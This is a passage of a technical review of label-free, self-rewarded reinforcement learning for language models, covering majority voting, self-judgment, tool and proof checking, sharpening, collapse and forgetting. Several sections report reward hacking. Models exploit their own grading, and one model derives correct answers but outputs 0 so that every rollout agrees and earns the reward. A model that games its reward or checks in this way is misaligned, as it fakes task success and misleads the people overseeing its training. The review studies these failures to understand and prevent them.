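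Self-judgment can score any kind of response, from a letter to a calculation. It depends on the model recognising faults in its own answers. The model may notice a missed instruction, such as a letter that runs over the requested length, but it is less likely to notice a misconception, because a model that ignored rotations when answering will probably ignore them again when grading. The judge also has the same weights as the model in training, so an update can raise the reward by making the grading more lenient. Yu and colleagues find only limited evidence that self-judgment consistently improves complex reasoning.

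Even a separate, much larger judge is often wrong. Chen and colleagues had a 72-billion-weight model assess answers to mathematics problems. It accepted 96.1 percent of the right answers, but 24.1 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong. A provider has no answer key for users' questions about law or medicine, so nobody would know what share of the accepted answers were wrong.

### Checking with tools

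Answers to some queries can be checked without relying on the model's own assessment. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called T3RL, in which a language model called the verifier translates each rollout into a short Python program and an interpreter runs it. If the program's result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout counts as several votes, five in the best-performing setting. T3RL then gives a reward of 1 to every rollout whose answer wins the weighted vote.

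Suppose only one of the three rollouts ending in 120 passes the check, and none of those ending in 720 does. The weighted vote is then seven to four for 120, so one successful check has reversed the direction of training. GRPO gives the three correct rollouts an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77.

The interpreter does the arithmetic reliably, but it does not check that the program represents the question. If the verifier's program also ignores rotations, it will compute 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and confirm 720. In tests, a verifier with 1.5 billion weights was right about 73 to 75 percent of the time. Most of the rollouts it passed were wrong, because the policy model got most of the questions wrong. Correct rollouts were still more likely to pass than wrong ones, which is why giving extra votes to rollouts that passed worked better than discarding every rollout that failed.

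T3RL scored higher than TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8 to 20.8 percent. That model reached only 16.7 percent when it acted as its own verifier. Two other models kept most of their gains when they did the same. With a very weak verifier, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under plain voting.

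T3RL checks every rollout, so it used 61 percent more tokens than TTRL when both sampled 64 rollouts. With 16 rollouts, however, T3RL scored 20.0 and used 60 percent fewer tokens than TTRL with 64, so a provider could save money by sampling less and checking more. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, T3RL used a logic solver instead of Python and raised accuracy from 52.1 to 78.5 percent, while TTRL lowered it to 48.6 percent. Liao and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that a tool can check reliably.

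### Proving the voted answer

JURY-RL sets a higher standard by using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to try to prove the answer that wins the rollouts' vote. One model translates the question and answer into a formal statement, a second checks the translation, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. If an attempt succeeds, the rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

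If no attempt succeeds, the reward mildly penalises the majority answer and favours the more popular of the remaining answers. Chen and colleagues give an example in which eight rollouts split 4/3/1, using a stronger penalty than in their experiments. Each of the four majority rollouts gets −0.025, each of the three rollouts with the second most common answer gets +0.108, and the remaining rollout gets −0.225. In the table example, this would move training away from 720 and towards 120.

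The fallback can also discourage right answers, because the system proved only 88.0 percent of those in the training set. For the other 12 percent, the fallback may also encourage a popular wrong answer. A proved answer can still be wrong, because the formal statement may differ from what the question asked. Wrong answers made up 15.5 percent of those the system accepted.

For a batch of 128 new questions, the proofs added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100. A judge model with 72 billion weights added 80 seconds. The added time fell during the experiments because training went through the same 7,500 problems six times and the system reused stored results. For a provider whose queries mostly arrive once, it would stay close to the initial level. Coverage also depends on the subject. The translator produced usable statements for 95.4 percent of the MATH-500 problems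 but only 66.7 percent of the AIME 2025 problems.

Chen and colleagues compared several rewards on the same training problems. The figures are average accuracies, in percent, over nine benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Entropy | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
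| Separate 72-billion-weight judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Proof of the voted answer | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Known answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Rewards based on proofs give scores close to those from known answers for all three models, but the differences between rewards are small, and another comparison casts doubt on them. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that rewards the majority answer when the proof fails. The system already rewards the majority answer when the proof succeeds, so this version is identical to plain majority voting. Yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.2 percent with it and 41.4 percent with plain voting. That 7.2-point gap is about three times the advantage of proofs over voting, and it must come from chance or an unreported difference in the set-up.

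### When checking is easier than solving

A model may be able to judge its own work reliably if checking an answer takes much less skill than finding it. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression can take a long search, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic. They trained models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 4,000 puzzles, and each model judged whether its own solutions were correct.

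This worked much better than rewarding low trajectory entropy. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own judgments, but accuracy recovered and stayed above 50 percent while the number of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the smaller model that had already learned to follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80. It succeeded with both judging prompts, whereas the base model succeeded with only one. He and colleagues do not make clear whether an exact scoring program only measured the results or also contributed to the training reward, so the experiment is weak evidence that self-judgment was enough.

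As in Countdown, answers to some user queries are easier to check than to produce. A provider can run code against tests, or check that a proposed timetable has no clashes. But checking whether advice about a tenancy dispute is sound takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The provider would have to leave such queries out of training, pay for outside judgment, or fall back on clustering, confidence or the model's own grades.

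## What repeated self-rewarded updates do to a model

One update on a wrong pseudo-label changes a model very little, but a provider that trains on live queries would make thousands of updates. Their main effect is sharpening, which moves probability toward answers the model already favoured. Sharpening raises accuracy wherever the favoured answer is right, but in most of the long experiments it ended in collapse.

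### How a majority grows

He and colleagues derive sharpening from the optimal policy under majority voting with a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of each majority response by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. If $p$ is the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer, its new value is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each full step multiplies the majority answer's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a majority answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to about 0.64 after one step, 0.83 after two, and 0.93 after three, whether or not it is correct.

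The probability keeps rising because the KL penalty in the derivation is relative to the previous step's policy. If the reference were a frozen copy of the original model and the majority answer stayed the same, the optimum for $\beta = 1$ would remain at 0.64 however long training continued. At the much smaller values of $\beta$ that developers use, a frozen reference would make little difference.

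He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the same answer wins the vote at every step and every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. In the limit, the model gives only the answer that won the first vote. The responses that end in this answer keep their original proportions relative to each other, so the model's explanations can still vary.

A real update goes only part of the way:

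$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta\,(p'_k - p_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the fraction of the distance covered. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 1, getting from 0.40 to 0.93 takes about 390 updates instead of three. He and colleagues checked the prediction on four MATH-500 problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answers started with only 7 to 15 percent of the probability and had 98.5 to 99.8 percent after 50 steps. None of them lost its lead along the way.

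Confidence rewards have a similar effect. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately, using trajectory entropy as the reward. After 100 passes over each problem, the model's default answer had changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the highest-reward rollout was usually right from the start, even though the default answer was wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

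The theorem treats each question separately, so it cannot explain some training results. If questions did not affect one another, accuracy on a training set would approach the initial majority-vote accuracy (the share of questions whose first majority answer was right) and then stay there. But a small model trained by Zuo and colleagues ended more than 20 points above that level, and other models have fallen almost to zero. Both results require training on one question to affect answers to others through the shared weights.

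### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tracked its performance throughout training. One run based rewards on majority voting and the other on the known answers. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained on its own votes at first matched or beat the one trained on known answers. Later its reward kept rising, but fewer of the rewards agreed with the known answers and its benchmark scores fell.

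They then varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the mini-batch size and the KL penalty across five self-generated rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Combining the most stable settings delayed collapse until about step 1,000, after roughly four passes through the problems. That is about 68,000 training examples, a small number for a service with millions of users. The number of steps only partly explains the collapse, since runs on very small problem sets avoided it.

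How soon collapse comes also depends on the model. In a comparison of seven models, with settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly, the share of correct rewards fell below 1 percent after between 14 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on true answers. In a separate comparison, the share fell nearly to zero by step 200 for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80 percent throughout for a version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable, but that second version had not collapsed when the run ended.

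Reusing old rollouts was especially damaging. In one test, the researchers sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, computed the rewards once and made 1,024 updates from them. Agreement reached 100 percent, and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. A provider that trained repeatedly on stored responses to save compute would be moving closer to this set-up.

### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

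The five rewards failed in different ways. Sequence probability made Qwen3-1.7B-Base confident and its responses far too short, while each of the two entropy rewards made it fill its responses with repeated text. With majority voting or self-certainty, the model declined more slowly and did not collapse during the first pass through the data.

A provider could spot very short or repetitive responses by reading a few of them. The slow decline under majority voting is probably harder to notice, since wrong responses can still be fluent and of normal length.

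The order in which rewards fail may not carry over to other models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting gave lasting improvement only with a model that had extra mathematical training. Self-certainty had been one of the two most stable rewards in the comparison by He and colleagues, so a provider cannot assume that a reward that was stable in one published comparison will be safe for its own model.

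### A model that answers 0

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. They also gave an early version of the convergence result.

Rahman and colleagues later observed this behaviour directly in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on science questions with majority voting. Its scores improved for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps. In two responses they print from step 846, the model worked out the right answer and then gave 0 as its final answer. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration from 100 grams of water, and the model correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction proportional to its speed, with constant $k$, and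 the model correctly derived $\tau_0/k$. Both responses received a reward of 1.0 because every rollout in the group had given the same final answer.

The model could still do the chemistry and the mechanics, but the step from its reasoning to its final answer had changed. A person who read the whole response might still find the right number, but a program that extracted only the final answer would get 0.

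The convergence theorem does not predict this outcome. Under the theorem, the model settles on its first majority answer to each question, and 0 is unlikely to have been that answer for both of these questions. Rahman and colleagues do not trace how the model came to answer 0. A plausible explanation is that a habit of ending with 0 can increase agreement on every question at once, whereas learning that the answer is 68.4 grams increases it on only one.

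When the vote is unanimous, the reward doesn't change the model, so only the KL penalty could move it back toward its earlier behaviour. In this run, the penalty's coefficient was just 0.001. If a single rollout did end in 68.4, training would make that answer even rarer.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this failure by also scoring the intermediate steps. Their reward is higher when most steps in a response make its own final answer more likely than the answers from other rollouts. Models trained with this reward stayed accurate for longer than those trained with majority voting, but the final scores were close. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 67.8 percent under TTRL. The method might slow the spread of a common wrong answer, but it could not detect one that every rollout already gives, because it needs at least two different final answers to compare.

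### The early race between answers

The assumption that the same answer wins every vote also fails when two answers start close together. Suppose the model answers the seating question with 720 50 percent of the time, 120 37.5 percent of the time and 60 otherwise. In a group of eight rollouts, 120 will get more votes than 720 about 28 percent of the time, and each time it does, training makes 120 more likely. A few lucky early votes can put the right answer ahead, and sharpening then favours it. He et al. saw stable majorities partly because they sampled 1,024 rollouts per step, which removes most of this chance variation.

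Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the runner-up wins. They use multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and each letter has a score, called a logit, that determines its probability. For two leading letters, their formula is

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0 + B}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right).$$

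Here $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two logits, $\eta$ is now the effective size of an update, $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $B$ is a correction for shared weights. When $B$ is zero, the model is equally likely to settle on either letter if their logits start equal, and a larger initial gap makes it more likely to settle on the letter with the higher logit. Smaller updates make the outcome less random, because more votes average out before the model settles on a letter.

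The correction $B$ comes from the kernel, a table of how strongly a push on one letter's logit moves each of the others. Training lowers the logits of the losing letters. If the leader's logit is closely tied to theirs, it falls too, so the runner-up can already be the likely winner before training starts. Hwang and colleagues compute the kernel from the untrained model, so they can predict the winner in advance.

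They tested this on 500 questions for each of three models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The main predictions came from a simulation that used the initial kernel. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than that of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The short formula did almost as well in the cases it covers, where no third letter catches up with the two leading letters. A version that left out the correction for shared weights did much worse.

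Hwang and colleagues count a question as decided when one letter reaches 95 percent. In the sets they trained for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another letter. For 113 of the 500 questions given to the smallest Qwen model, the leading letter was wrong and the runner-up was right. On those questions, the early votes and the kernel could determine whether the model ended up permanently right or wrong.

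Training on many questions together made it harder to predict the winning answer from the initial ranking. The answer that led at the start won 83 percent of the time when each question had its own run, but only 68 percent when 64 questions shared a run. Training on some questions also changed how often each answer letter won on the others. This effect is similar to, but milder than, the answer-0 failure, in which one answer spread to every question.

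The experiments trained adapters without clipping or a KL penalty, and each answer was one of ten letters. Numerical answers and written arguments can take many more forms, so the competition among possible answers may turn out differently. A query that arrives only once would also get too few updates of its own for the model to settle on one answer, though a question asked by thousands of users might get enough.

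### Why wrong votes can do little harm

He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which the base model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. This suggests that training does more than reinforce each question's initial majority answer, since reinforcing wrong answers should only do harm.

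In a related experiment, He et al. trained the model on one of six problems at a time. The highest-reward rollout was usually wrong on each of them, yet two problems outside the training set still changed from wrong to right. The same two had improved in the earlier single-problem runs. The model's most confident rollout on these two was already usually right, so they were easy cases. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes the first gains from such training to learning the expected answer format, which would help even when the rewarded answers are wrong.

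*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a more general explanation. Each update combines the gradients from a batch of questions and applies them to shared weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions' gradients caused the rest. One wrong pseudo-label therefore had little influence even on its own question.

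Many wrong pseudo-labels could still add up if their errors point in a common direction. Vectors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number. When vectors share a direction, their sum eventually grows in proportion to their number. With 100 times as many questions, the sum of unrelated errors would grow tenfold, while a shared useful signal would grow up to a hundredfold.

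Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the true-answer update and a part at right angles to it. The first part changes only the size of the step. The second changes its direction, and its length relative to the true-answer update is $R$:

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of those questions whose majority answer is wrong. The typical size is $s_e$ for the errors and $s_g$ for the true-answer gradients. The average alignment between questions is $\rho_e$ for the errors and $\rho_g$ for the gradients, and it is zero when there is no shared direction.

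Suppose 30 percent of the majorities are wrong, the two sizes are equal and $\rho_g$ is 0.022, a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors have no shared direction, $R$ falls from about 0.21 for a batch of 256 questions to 0.02 for 25,600. If they are as well aligned as the true gradients, $R$ falls only from 0.35 to 0.30. A provider with heavy traffic could therefore average out unrelated mistakes, but not a mistake that many queries share.

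The measured errors were almost unrelated. On Qwen3-4B-Base, they were no better aligned than the updates from a random reward. Wilson and colleagues also measured the cosine between updates, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction. After they corrected for the random choice of questions, the cosine between majority-vote and true-answer updates was about 1 on all five models they tested. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

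This comparison excludes questions on which the rollouts were all right or all wrong, because rewards based on the true answers produce no update in those cases. This removed 92 of the 256 questions in the main batch. When every rollout is wrong, majority voting can still reinforce the most common wrong answer, so the close match does not cover the questions the model finds hardest.

Wilson and colleagues also tested how the pattern of reward errors matters, apart from their number. When they flipped 20 percent of the true rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they flipped the same share but chose the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, the cosine between the expected update and the true one fell to 0.29. With 31 percent flipped by the same rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

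In actual training, majority-vote rewards improved single answers almost as much as rewards based on true answers did, but they improved majority answers much less. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers had risen from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with voting, but to 84.5 percent with true answers. Voting had mostly trained the model to give on its first attempt an answer it could already reach by a vote.

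Training also corrected some wrong majority answers. Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of those had a right one by step 20, about three times as many as repeated sampling would change by chance. The model had not trained on any of these problems, so the corrections came from training on others.

### When the errors stop cancelling

Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions and on questions that the model trains on repeatedly. A model that ignores rotations when counting arrangements will make related mistakes about round tables, necklaces and keys on a ring, and the errors in the resulting updates may well add up rather than cancel. A habit of answering 0 is the extreme case, because the same wrong behaviour earns a reward on every question. Errors are more likely to cancel when queries are varied and fresh,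 while repeated updates on one question recreate the conditions of the sharpening theorem.

How many wrong pseudo-labels a model can tolerate depends on what it learned earlier. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers in a training set with the model's most common wrong answer, which is the label majority voting assigns when the majority is wrong. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the answers replaced. Llama models did worse in those subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph problems. The Llama models reached high training rewards quickly, but often with reasoning that did not support their answers.

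Earlier training can change this. A Llama model with 3 billion weights learned little from majority voting unless Rahman and colleagues first trained it on worked reasoning. It improved further when they also gave it 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. The same loop could therefore help a provider's model in subjects it knows well and harm it in subjects it knows poorly.

Pseudo-labels also become less useful as they age. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen copy of the original model were almost as accurate as votes from the current model, but produced far less of the useful update. A provider that computed pseudo-labels once and reused them for weeks would lose much of the benefit.

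Even fresh votes add some error at each step. Between steps 3 and 11, these errors accumulated slightly faster than they would if their directions were unrelated, but more slowly than the useful signal. By step 20, the majority-vote update still pointed almost the same way as the true-answer update, but the share of responses with a readable final answer had fallen from 84 percent at step 8 to 75 percent. He et al. saw collapse at about step 1,000 in their most stable run, which used a smaller model and different problems. Neither team measured how the errors line up between steps 20 and 1,000, so it is unknown how much warning of collapse a change in their alignment would give.

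## From a fixed set of problems to an open stream of queries

He et al. found one setting in which label-free training did not collapse, where the model trains repeatedly on a small set of problems. They recommend this kind of test-time training as a safe application. Live traffic is nearly the opposite, because it contains a vast number of different queries and most arrive only once.

### Stable on 128 problems, unstable on 512

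To see how much the number of problems matters, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k. Every run had 600 updates with 32 problems per update, so the model went through the smallest subset 600 times and the largest just over once.

Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model gamed its reward with 512 or more. The researchers repeated the runs on the three smallest sets with three random seeds. None of the runs on 32 problems collapsed, and all of the runs on 512 did.

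He et al. suggest that a model can learn 32 answers as isolated facts without changing how it approaches other problems, whereas learning hundreds requires changes that affect everything it does. In support, they report that after 600 updates, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 for 32 problems and about twice that for 512.

This is modest support, because a factor of two is small next to the difference in outcome, and the divergence in each run was measured only on that run's training problems. The number of updates was also fixed, so a larger set meant both more variety and fewer repeats, and either could have caused the instability. The distinction matters little to a provider, since live traffic has more variety and fewer repeats than any of these sets. The run on 16,384 problems, which most closely resembles a live stream, was one of the unstable ones.

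Some models get worse even when they train on a small set of problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran TTRL on five models. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, training collapsed for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both of which started with less than 1 percent of answers right. On 1,351 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the same Qwen model's accuracy fell from 39.5 to 10.9 percent, while a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's rose from 72.4 to 76.1 percent.

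Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a wrong pseudo-label. The majority answer among the sampled rollouts may differ by chance from the model's most probable answer, which happens less often with more rollouts. The most probable answer may also be wrong itself, in which case more rollouts make the majority more likely to settle on it. This second problem is presumably common when a weak model attempts competition mathematics. They report the score of the last checkpoint, not the best one, because in practice nobody knows in advance when a decline will begin.

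### A race between separate answers and a shared bias

The sharpening theorem gives no reason for the number of questions to matter, but *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers one. Some weights shift the answers to all questions in the same way, for example by making one number or format more likely. Training on any question changes these shared weights, whereas the weights specific to one question change only when that question comes up.

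Ding's mathematical model has $N$ questions, each with two possible answers, + and −. If the language model answers question $i$ with + with probability $p_i$, the logit $z_i = \ln(p_i/(1-p_i))$ is zero when the model is undecided and moves away from zero as it becomes more certain. The logit has two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The number $u_i$ belongs to question $i$ alone. The number $v$ is a bias that all questions share, and $\lambda$ is the strength with which it moves each answer. With three votes per question, the average push on a logit is

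$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

which favours whichever answer is ahead. Over many updates with step size $\eta$, the logits follow

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $t$ counts updates and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all questions. The first term is the sharpening of one question. It contains $1/N$ because a question in a larger set comes up less often. The second term is the movement of the shared bias, to which every update contributes, whichever questions it uses.

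Suppose half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, equally strongly. Their pushes on the shared bias cancel until random sampling tilts it slightly, say towards +. While the model is unsure, with $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79, the tilt makes the questions leaning towards + push harder and the others push less, so the tilt grows at a rate that does not depend on $N$. The tilt shrinks once $p$ leaves this range, but that takes time proportional to $N$, so the tilt grows for longer in a larger set.

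By the time the questions leave the uncertain range, the tilt has grown by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$, where

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}.$$

Here $a$ is the size of the logits at the start, $F(a)$ is the push at that point, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the push at the edge of the uncertain range, where it is strongest. If $\delta$ is the size of the first random tilt, the tilt becomes large enough to flip the questions leaning the other way when $\delta e^{\Lambda}$ reaches about 1. Solving for $N$ gives the critical number of problems:

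$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

Above $N_c$, all questions end up with the same answer. This would explain failures like that of the model that answered 0 to questions about sugar and wheels.

Ding tested the formula in simulations with random batches and real votes. Collapse began once $\Lambda$ passed about 2.6, and accuracy then fell from 80 to 50 percent, the level of chance. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a leading answer that starts at 62 percent, that threshold gives an $N_c$ of about 510, close to the 536 that Ding fitted to the simulated runs. If the leading answer starts at 73 percent, $N_c$ rises to about 4,500. Using 16 times as many questions per update only about doubled $N_c$. The similarity between 536 and the 512 problems in the experiment by He and colleagues is a coincidence, because Ding chose $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a pretrained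 language model.

A second test used a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. It read six digits and judged whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. As the theory predicts, label-free training collapsed more often when there were more problems and when the starting network was less confident. Ding then built a version whose answer had to flip when the two halves of the input were swapped, which rules out a bias common to all inputs. This version never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared bias. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism in a network of this size.

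The numerical predictions were much weaker. Ding estimated each network's chance of collapse before label-free training. The estimates were on the correct side of 50 percent in 71 percent of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time, although they ranked the networks fairly well by risk. For one confident network, the equivalent of the logarithm in the formula was 0.000, which should rule out collapse at any $N$, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Part of the error arose because training changed how strongly the questions influenced one another, which is fixed in the theory.

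Ding also tried a bonus that kept the two answers equally common overall. This stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow a different shared pattern. A provider that checked only whether answers stayed varied would miss this kind of failure.

### Queries that arrive once

In Ding's model, the unstable period ends because every question returns many times. If each query arrives only once, none comes up often enough to settle. New queries that the model is unsure about would keep pushing the shared bias, so live traffic would be riskier than any fixed set.

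This extrapolation goes beyond what Ding tested, and two features of real traffic count against it. A strong model answers many queries confidently, which weakens the tilt. Queries also resemble one another, so training on one seating problem can make the model more confident in its answer to the next. In Ding's theory, if this spillover is strong enough relative to the shared bias, no number of questions causes collapse. But training weakened the spillover in some of the small Transformers.

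Variety also has an advantage, because the errors that Wilson and colleagues measured on different questions mostly cancelled out. But they measured only the first 20 updates, and a shared bias too small to notice in that time could still grow exponentially later. Both findings could be true if variety helps at first and does harm later. A long run on queries that never repeat would be the best test.

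Traffic also comes in bursts. After a news event or a widely taken exam, thousands of people may ask nearly the same question within hours. Training on all of their queries would bring back the repeated updates that the sharpening theorem describes. A provider could remove near-duplicates before training. He et al. drew their problems at random, so their experiment did not measure the effect of a burst.

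### Forgetting when the topic changes

The mix of queries also changes over longer periods. Tax questions peak before filing deadlines, a new product attracts a new kind of customer, and expansion abroad brings more languages. Some of this distribution shift is a reaction to the model itself, but much of it would happen anyway. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026), from the freelance marketplace Upwork, cites such shifts as the reason customer-facing models need continual updates.

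Research on test-time reinforcement learning has mostly assumed a single domain, as the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) points out. A deployed model may receive queries about mathematics, then code, then science, with nothing to mark the change of domain.

Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to such a stream in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B without labels for 3,000 steps, first on MATH-500, then on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and finally on medical questions from MedQA. They tested it on all three throughout. Under TTRL and similar methods, scores on the earlier datasets fell after training moved on, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

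Under TTRL, the model often still had the skill it seemed to have lost. At least one of 32 attempts at a question was often right, but a single attempt was right much less often, so the loss still affects a user who receives only one answer.

Some of the damage occurred during the mathematics stage, before the subject changed. With two questions per update, the score on MATH-500 rose from 5 to about 45 percent and then fell to 27 percent. With 20 questions per update, it rose smoothly but reached only about 10 percent. These figures are for the researchers' own method, and TTRL followed a similar pattern. A provider would probably use far larger batches, which may make training steadier but slower.

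The method makes slightly altered copies of the model, takes one rollout from each and takes a vote among the rollouts. Forgetting was slower than with the other methods but did not stop.

Training on one subject at a time is a severe test, because ordinary traffic mixes subjects and the model still gets some practice in all the common ones. But freezing the weights would not remove the underlying difficulty. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) examines agents that revise the software around a model instead of its weights, and a change they make for one task also applies to every later task.

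Models can also become too specialised even when the rewards are sound. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) trained models for one benchmark at a time, with rewards from known answers and software tests. Each model did best on its target benchmark and far worse on unrelated ones, though training on coding carried over to mathematics better than the reverse. The comparison was between the trained models, so a low score on an unrelated benchmark may reflect a smaller gain rather than a loss. The training left out the KL penalty on the grounds that a model built for one task need not stay close to the original, a reason that does not apply to a provider that serves everyone from the same weights.

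Rare skills are probably the most at risk. Suppose a provider trains on 10,000 queries a day, and one query in 100,000 is in Faroese. The model would train on a Faroese query about once every ten days, while 100,000 other queries change the same weights. The KL penalty would seldom register damage to the model's Faroese, because few batches would contain any. Neither Hao and colleagues nor Hübotter and colleagues tested rare languages, so this risk is an inference.

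A common defence is replay, which mixes older examples into new training. Without labels, the older examples are paired with the model's own earlier answers. The Upwork method keeps a small memory of synthetic examples derived from the model's predictions. On streams of text classification tasks, it scored 6.6 points higher than the strongest comparison method on a measure of performance over the whole stream. The method does not use reinforcement learning, and classifying texts is much simpler than answering open questions.

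Wang and colleagues' variant of TTRL caches the rollouts for a question when they all agree. If a later vote on the same question favours a different answer, training pulls the model back towards the stored rollouts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 58.4 percent on MATH-500 with the cache and 56.3 percent without it. But the cache helps only if the same question returns, which is rare in live traffic, and it also preserves wrong answers when the rollouts are unanimous.

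### The longer record of image classifiers

Models that keep learning from unlabeled data have a longer history in image recognition, where the main studies date from 2022 and 2023. In a typical experiment, a classifier trained on clear photographs receives a stream of pictures distorted by noise, blur or fog, and adapts as they arrive. One influential method, Tent, makes the classifier more confident in whatever it predicts, much as an entropy reward does in a language model.

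In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images whose distortions changed gradually. All but one of the leading methods ended up less accurate than the same classifier without adaptation. On the streams of medium difficulty, the classifier's accuracy was 17.3 percent without adaptation and 1.4 percent with Tent.

The problem did not show up in shorter tests. On an older benchmark with a tenth as many images, a method called ETA scored 43.8 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for the unadapted classifier, but ETA scored only 1.1 percent on the long streams of medium difficulty.

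The remedy, also called RDumb, returns the classifier to its original weights every 1,000 steps, discarding everything it has learned. It scored 38.9 percent on the medium streams and matched or beat the earlier methods, which were designed to learn indefinitely, on every benchmark in the study.

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) examines a pattern like seasonal traffic by running image classifiers through the same series of distortions 20 times. A classifier adapted with RoTTA misclassified 24.6 percent of the images on the first pass and 70.3 percent on the twentieth, while the unadapted classifier misclassified 43.5 percent. By the end, the RoTTA classifier labelled almost every animal a deer and almost every vehicle an aeroplane. RDumb's error rate stayed at about 32 percent.

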